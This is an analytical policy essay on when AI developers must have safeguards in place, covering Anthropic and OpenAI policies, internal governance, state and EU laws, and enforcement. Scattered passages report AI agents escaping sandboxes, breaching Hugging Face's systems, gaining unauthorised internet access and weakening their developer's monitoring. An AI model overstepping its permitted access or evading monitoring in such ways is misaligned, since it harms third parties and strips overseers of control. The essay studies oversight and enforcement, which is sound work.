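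The argument about rivals depends on how much more dangerous they become when a careful developer stops. Suppose the careful developer adds one percentage point a year to the risk of a catastrophe, and each of two careless rivals adds two. If the careful developer stops, the total falls from about five points to four. To cancel that gain, its absence would have to add half a point to each rival's risk, for example because they no longer benefit from its research or feel pressure to match its standards. That is conceivable if the developer drops out for good, but much less likely during a pause of a few weeks, when its safety researchers can keep working on its existing models.

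Recent experience also suggests that a short pause need not be ruinous. OpenAI stopped some of its training for weeks in the summer of 2026 and still released Astra in September. Nobody has tested what happens to a leading developer that pauses for a year.

Another objection is that each company can cite the others as a reason not to delay. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that a developer that holds back alone may fall behind its competitors, and each counts the other among those competitors. Suppose two companies with weak safeguards both adopt Anthropic's second commitment. Neither has to delay, because neither can show that the other's safeguards are strong. The commitment would require a delay only after one of them improved its safeguards and proved it, a step both consider risky to take alone. Conditional promises can still be useful once outside inspectors can verify safeguards, because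 each company would then know when its own promise applied.

Critics also worry about losing the pressure of a deadline. A company that must stop training if its security is late has a strong reason to start early, and Anthropic counts this pressure among its policy's past successes. It hopes the public goals in its roadmap will have a similar effect, and one already has. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company aimed to develop, by 1 January 2027, a method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It finished on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early.

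This suggests that a public target can drive work without the threat of a pause. But the target was fairly modest. It covered only filters for chemical and biological weapons, and when Anthropic set the date, it had "moderate confidence" of meeting the target. SL4 would cost far more and disrupt researchers' work, so missing a public target may not put enough pressure on the company to finish it.

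Others question how binding the old promises were. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the February change, an Anthropic employee notes that the company could always revise its policy. Earlier versions also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The employee acknowledges that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Even a revisable rule has some force, though, because a company that wants to break it must first change it in public and explain why. Anthropic did so in February, and now has far fewer rules of this kind.

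In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the first part of a two-part critique, Mowshowitz asks whether Anthropic broke its promises and how much it had benefited from people relying on them. In the second part, he concludes that the company has almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models, writing that it promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what counts as one. This is somewhat too strong, since Anthropic must delay in the first two competitor situations, but it also decides whether those situations have arisen.

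Mowshowitz, reading Anthropic's October filing, adds that self-improving AI is the core of the company's business plan and that Anthropic claims it will lose to rivals without such AI. That plan leads directly towards the threshold for which Anthropic recommends the strongest safeguards. Anthropic could reply that someone will build these systems anyway and that a careful company should be among the first. That reply is weaker if Anthropic also gives up the rules that made it more careful than others.

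### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic reported meeting its threshold for automated AI research, at which it recommends that the whole industry adopt security near SL4. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how the company's filings changed over two weeks. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

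The day before, Anthropic had published its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model. It did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. This is compatible with the filing, which concerns the direction of the company's research rather than a single model. But Anthropic does not specify in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. It had also kept METR from publishing some of its forecasts, on the grounds that they could help other developers.

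Anthropic may have been late, as METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, nearly four months before the announcement. METR calculated from figures in the private version of Anthropic's August report that progress was 1.97 times as fast as the baseline, just short of the doubling that the threshold requires. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold. METR also agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had not taken part in its investigation, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

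In place of the 2025 policy's security condition for further training, the current policy has these consequences:

| Measure | Status | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Regular risk report, including progress on the company's plans | Required | By mid-February 2027, six months after the last one |
| Full review by outsiders | Required if a report covers a model past the threshold and leaves out information important for judging the risk | Reviewers have about 30 days to comment |
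| Separate analysis of a model in internal use | Required if the model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed | Within 30 days of that finding |
| Logs of all critical AI development, ambitious security research, alignment assessments | Company plans | No date in the policy |
| Security near SL4, controls that bind even the chief executive | Recommended to the whole industry | No date |
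| Delay of training or release | Required in the first two competitor situations | Until the safety case or safeguards are strong enough, or the lead disappears |

Because Anthropic based its finding on expected models, some of the required measures may not yet apply. If the finding had concerned a model already in internal use that posed significantly greater risks, a separate analysis would have been due within 30 days, by 10 December. That 30-day period may not have started. Anthropic said on 10 November that it was still evaluating the implications and would report further.

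The competitor situations can apply before a highly capable model exists, since the first covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". But Anthropic would need clear evidence that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were not close behind for the first to apply, and strong evidence about every relevant rival's safeguards for the second. Neither seems likely based on public information, so Anthropic has probably met its most serious threshold without being required to slow down.

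According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic had selected and started two ambitious security research projects by April as part of its plans. Starting this research does not mean the security is in place, and Anthropic still firmly promises only to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Its 2025 definition of ASL-3 excluded attacks by states that specifically target Anthropic, which are among the attacks SL4 is meant to stop. The company's actual defences may now be stronger, but it withholds some details to avoid helping attackers.

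Anthropic has acknowledged weaknesses in another part of its security. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it attributed incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems partly to "a failure of operational security". In three of them, a mistake in the set-up of an outside company's test environment had given the models internet access. The incidents involved models reaching outside systems, not anyone breaking in to steal the weights, so they are only indirect evidence of how secure the weights are.

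Anthropic then chose to delay a model, though it had no duty to slow down. On 30 November, CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that the company was postponing the release to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the company's filing that it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. The delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes hold back a release alone, at least for a few weeks. The delay is weaker evidence about training, which Anthropic did not say it would stop.

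Anthropic also called for federal pauses in AI training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for legislation and argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong.

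## Who enforces the timing?

Companies mostly enforce their own timing rules. Executives decide whether a safeguard is ready, staff can report a breach, and outsiders usually find out only if the company tells them. State and European laws have begun to add outside enforcement, but the state laws mainly require companies to publish a policy and follow it. As of early December 2026, no authority was publicly known to have penalised a developer for putting a safeguard in place too late.

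### Who can stop a run or a release

According to Anthropic, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what follows for training and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually receive the decision afterwards. The officer also interprets the policy and receives reports of breaches. The same person may therefore decide whether a deadline applies, whether the company met it, and what to do about an employee who thinks it did not.

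At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI notes that the group cannot "filibuster", because leadership may decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision, but this helps more with a release than after a theft or break-in during training. The September 2026 guidelines let any one of several senior leaders veto a reinforcement learning run, which is a stronger check than the *Preparedness Framework* provides.

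OpenAI's directors also have an unusual legal duty to consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions. This is one of 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained before they let the company restructure, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that has followed the restructuring. A director should therefore not count lost sales as a reason to release a model before its safeguards are ready. But the duty matters only for decisions that reach the board, and leadership makes most safety and security decisions.

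At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body decides whether to approve external releases and high-risk internal use. None of the three companies' policies lets an outside organisation stop a training run.

### How staff report a breach

Employees are the most likely to know that a test was late or that a run began before its security was ready. Anthropic lets them report a suspected breach anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. A complaint about the officer must go to at least one board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it will notify the board promptly and "may" tell the public, so a confirmed breach could stay secret.

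Staff also need enough information to recognise a breach. Until July 2026, Anthropic shared its unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now requires sharing them with at least 200 employees. A smaller group lowers the chance of a leak, but fewer people can compare the full report with what they see at work. OpenAI's employees may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits on highly sensitive information. They report possible breaches under the company's general policy on raising concerns.

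California's SB 53 gives some of these channels legal force. Large developers must offer an anonymous way to report serious dangers and violations of the law, and must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. The law's special protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher without those duties who notices that a run started before new access controls were working might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law may still protect someone who reports a violation.

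### What outside reviewers check

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. Under the policy, this review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could find that Anthropic published a risk report on time and sent it to the right people, without checking whether the report's conclusions were correct.

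Anthropic published its August 2026 report on schedule, but in November METR concluded that the report had understated how much Anthropic's AI research was accelerating, which bears directly on the threshold for automated research. A review that checked only procedure could still have passed the report.

METR had access to the private version, but its review came about three months after publication. Anthropic's formal external reviews can also come late, so for now they can influence the next decision more easily than the one they examine. The two executives normally approve a report before it goes to the board and the trust. Anthropic sends it to outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The company hopes to have reviewers finish before the board and the trust consider the report, and may require this later.

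Under Anthropic's rules, these reviewers' organisation may have no financial interest in the company, and the people involved may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. The trust must approve the choice. Such reviewers may be scarce, because the field is small and people move between its institutions. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, lists contributors who have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports.

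OpenAI makes a looser commitment. In its 2025 framework, it promises outside testing of a model's dangerous abilities if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and a suitable tester is available. The embedded assessments it announced in November 2026 are only a pilot.

### A duty to have safeguards or a duty to keep promises

A law can enforce timing in two ways. It can require a particular safeguard before a particular stage, such as protection against state hackers before a company trains a model that could automate AI research. Or it can require the company to write, publish and follow its own rules, in which case a company that promises little can comply easily.

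California adopted the second kind after considering the first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. According to a California State Assembly document, the bill would have required developers to put comprehensive safety and security protocols in place "before initiating training" and to add reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audit, before release. It would also have banned the use or release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

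SB 53, which Newsom signed the following year, lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence about those precautions, and it gives the state powers to check what they disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning: AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to the first kind, because it requires developers to reduce risks, though it lets them choose most of the measures.

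| Law | In force | Main duty | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Report on a new model by deployment; critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and undergo independent audits | Yearly audits from 2028 |
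| European Union, AI Act | Duties since August 2025; Commission's power to fine since August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks, and secure the model | Notice within two weeks of meeting the computing threshold, or of knowing that a model will meet it |

### The three state laws

SB 53 applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each developer's framework must explain how it protects the weights of unreleased models, manages the risks of using models internally, and reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not set a minimum standard for security before release or for internal use.

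The firmest deadline is release, when the developer must publish a report on the new model. For internal use, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under these provisions, and they are capped at $1 million per violation. That is about 1.3% of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, so a company might find it cheaper to pay the penalty than to delay a major model.

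The most serious known failure of safeguards during development was OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. The Next Web, citing Politico, reports that it fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain this, since loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to bring it out and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

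*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, considers the narrower coverage a mistake. OpenAI has since called for a tougher version of the law. SB 1047's requirement of safeguards before training would have been better suited to the July breach, but it might not have prevented it, because OpenAI already had a sandbox and some kind of monitoring. A regulator would have needed to discover that these were inadequate before the agents got past them.

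New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A shorter deadline helps other organisations that a runaway agent might attack, but only if the developer has noticed the problem. In July, the agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for days before OpenAI knew.

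The three laws have much in common, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois goes furthest in checking compliance, as the first state to require yearly independent audits. An audit can review the months before a release more easily than a report published on launch day can. But the audits don't start until 2028, and because they are yearly, one may come long after a missed deadline.

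### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or of knowing that it will. Because companies plan large training runs in advance, the Commission can learn about a model before its training finishes.

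Developers of such models must assess and reduce severe risks, including those from development, and provide adequate cybersecurity. These duties to protect people apply whatever the company has promised. The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

The code has the clearest timing rules of the four regimes. Signatories agree to continue developing, using or offering a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. They test it at suitable points along the way and fully assess it before putting it on the European market. Their security has to keep pace with the model's capabilities throughout its life. They must give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, though in some cases they may submit an interim report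 first and the full one up to 15 working days later. The first report on a serious incident is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, with a limit of 5 days for a theft of weights.

The company still defines acceptable risk itself, so a lenient developer could easily satisfy the condition for further training. But it has to give its reasoning to the Commission, which can ask questions, demand access to the model and, if necessary, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which is much harder to treat as a cost of doing business than California's $1 million.

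The act is weaker on models that a company never sells. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, although its duties for a marketed model cover risks that arose during development. OpenAI did not plan to release the main model in the Hugging Face breach. A regulator might struggle to apply the act's main duties to such a model, however dangerous it was.

### Which promises the law enforces

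State law might not enforce the strictest timing rules in companies' policies. Anthropic says it handles legal requirements that exceed or differ from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, such as those in SB 53, in separate documents. Similarly, OpenAI's framework under SB 53 is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its *Preparedness Framework*.

The two OpenAI documents describe the most dangerous level of hacking ability in almost the same words, but only the *Preparedness Framework* requires staff to halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Under the legal document, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" if its remaining risk is acceptable. That document covers only models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. To enforce the halt under SB 53, a prosecutor would first have to argue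 that it is part of OpenAI's legal framework. OpenAI's statement that the two documents together describe its practices would help that argument.

Companies can have legitimate reasons for keeping separate documents. California, the European Union and the companies define severe risk differently, and a policy that combined all their definitions would be hard to use. A company may also be more willing to set itself ambitious rules if it won't be fined for small departures from them. But the public may assume that a strict rule is legally enforceable.

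Companies can also change their frameworks. Under SB 53, a developer that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. If a company dropped a safeguard requirement on 1 March and released the model on 2 March, it could wait until 31 March to publish the change, after the public had been using the model for four weeks. The report due at release might reveal the missing safeguard, but the law does not require the company to disclose the new rule before relying on it. Anthropic's policy is better on this point because the company promises to publish each new version on or before the date it takes effect.

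### The evaluation that was three days late

Anthropic reported the first acknowledged breach of a timing rule in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit. At the growth rate Anthropic estimated at the time, effective compute would increase by about 3% in three days, far less than the sixfold buffer.

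Anthropic argued that the delay had let its teams draw out the model's abilities better, and that the risk was minimal. This is convincing on safety. The same review listed other shortfalls that probably mattered more. Staff had replaced the tests for autonomous abilities named in the policy without updating the policy, and the tests in one field had not been designed to show the promised buffer.

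Anthropic itself found the breach, judged how serious it was and chose the remedy, which was to extend the limit to six months. Outsiders knew about the three-day delay only because the company told them. An admission like this deserves some credit, and punishing it harshly would discourage others. But a company that never reports a late test may be less honest than Anthropic was.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

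In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The group said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against a misaligned model at that level, and that the company did not appear to have them in place before deployment. OpenAI replied that the rule applied only to models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long series of actions without direction, and that it believed this model did not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

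The dispute is about how to read a table in the 2025 framework. The column listing safeguards requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. In the next column, which describes the danger, OpenAI refers to models that could bypass its controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. On the plainest reading, the Midas Project is right, because the requirement does not mention autonomy as a condition. OpenAI's reading is still possible, since each safeguard is meant to address the danger described next to it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

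If the requirement applied, the words "large-scale internal deployment" meant the safeguards were due when OpenAI's staff began using the model on a large scale, possibly before the public release that prompted the complaint. Outsiders could see the release date but not when internal use began or how many people were involved.

OpenAI's defence also depends on its assessment of long-range autonomy, which it acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure. It relied instead on substitute tests and expert judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world in completing tasks by itself. The uncertainty counted in OpenAI's favour under its reading of its own rule, but would have counted against it under a rule that requires safeguards unless a danger can be ruled out.

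OpenAI admitted that the wording was ambiguous and explained its meaning in the safety report released with the model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. That criticism holds even if OpenAI was right about the safeguards, because a company that settles the meaning of a rule on launch day can choose the meaning that allows the launch.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding or penalty had become public by early December. The complaint therefore remains unresolved, and no breach has been proven.

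### A second complaint and a lawsuit

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking a commitment in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied, and pointed to its other published evaluations.

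This complaint is easier to check because anyone can read the reports and look for the tiers. It is also less serious, since a missing label doesn't prove that a safeguard was missing. This is a general problem with laws that enforce companies' own policies, because the violations that outsiders can prove most easily are often about paperwork.

California then sued OpenAI on different grounds on 16 November, using state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance that are much older and broader than SB 53. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. It alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled people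 about its precautions.

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesman said the suit seems to single out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. He also said OpenAI has been transparent, publishing detailed technical and independent reports, and has strengthened its safeguards. The state also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed protections during experiments. Some tests require removing protections, so the stronger allegation is that OpenAI then failed to contain and monitor the models.

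Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit seeks $2,500 for each proven violation by each of the two defendants. The state would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to match the $1 million maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. The requested court orders could matter more than the penalties. If a judge ordered OpenAI to have certain controls in place before it tests or trains dangerous models, the company could not change that timing rule on its own.

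Consumer law gives voluntary promises some force, because a company that advertises a safeguard it does not have may be misleading its customers. But it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A public nuisance claim avoids that problem because it depends on the danger to the public, not on what the company said.

Other authorities are investigating too. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena in August. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office) describes a group of 15 states seeking answers. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) mentions reports of a widening federal inquiry into several developers. None of these investigations has produced a public penalty for a late safeguard.

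### Proving that a safeguard was late

To prove that a company broke a timing rule, an investigator needs to know when the model reached the threshold and when the safeguard began to work. Companies usually publish neither date. They may announce the day they concluded that a model had crossed a threshold, but the model could have crossed it weeks earlier.

Suppose a company tests a model on 1 June and finds it below a threshold, introduces the required security on 5 July, and finds the model above the threshold on 1 August. If the model was equally likely to have crossed on any day between the tests, there is about a 56% chance (34 days out of 61) that it crossed before the security was ready. A civil court that asks what is more likely than not might narrowly find a breach, but the finding would rest on the assumption that each day was equally likely, which the company would certainly dispute.

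Now suppose there was also a test on 3 July. If the model was still below the threshold, the chance that the security came late falls to about 7% (2 days out of 29). If it was above, the security was certainly late. One extra dated result can therefore settle a question that the other two leave open, and it can protect an honest company from a false accusation.

Investigators could sometimes produce a missing test result by testing checkpoints that the company saved during training. The company would have to keep those checkpoints and protect every copy from theft. Later tests may also reveal abilities that nobody knew how to find at the time, so the company could have missed that the model had crossed the threshold despite taking reasonable care. A fair investigator would use the methods available when the company made its decision, unless the aim is to find out how dangerous the model was.

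To establish the second date, an investigator needs security records. Access logs, change records and the results of attempted break-ins could show when each control started working and whether it covered every copy of the weights. Alerts from monitoring systems could also show this, if nobody had switched them off. In October, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened its monitoring, so a system's records may be unreliable for the period the investigator needs to check.

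A company could make its records harder to alter without publishing them. It could compute a cryptographic hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each test report or log and send it to a regulator the same day. An inspector could later check that the file had not changed since then. The hash would not prove that the test was good or the log complete, but it would stop the company from rewriting either one undetected after an accident.

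Legal powers help less than one might expect. California subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September as part of a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In its complaint less than seven weeks later, the state said its subpoenas had so far produced little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 cases, which is at most about a third of them.

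### What an inspection before release can show

An inspector who arrives shortly before release can test the finished model for dangerous abilities and try to break its refusals and classifiers. If the safeguards fail, the company can still hold the model back. Inspection at this stage works well for rules about public misuse, because that misuse cannot begin until the model is released.

Inspection is much less useful for earlier deadlines. An inspector may find excellent security on the day of the visit, but neither that nor the absence of a known theft shows that the weights were safe four months before. The inspector also can't tell from the finished model whether staff used it without monitoring, or whether an agent reached the internet during training. Answering those questions requires records from the time and interviews with the people involved.

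The company also chooses what to submit for inspection. It may submit one version of a model and release a slightly different one, so the inspector needs a way to confirm that they match. A model that the company uses only internally never gets a release inspection, even if it is the company's most capable model.

To enforce rules about training and internal use, outsiders therefore need access while the work is going on. They could choose some test dates themselves, see the results before the company decides whether to continue, and check that the required controls are working on the systems that hold the weights. This access adds a security risk, because an intruder could impersonate or bribe the people who have it. Inspectors can reduce that risk by examining logs and running tests on the developer's premises, without taking away a copy of the model. They can check only the training runs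 they know about, so a developer would also have to tell them before each large run.
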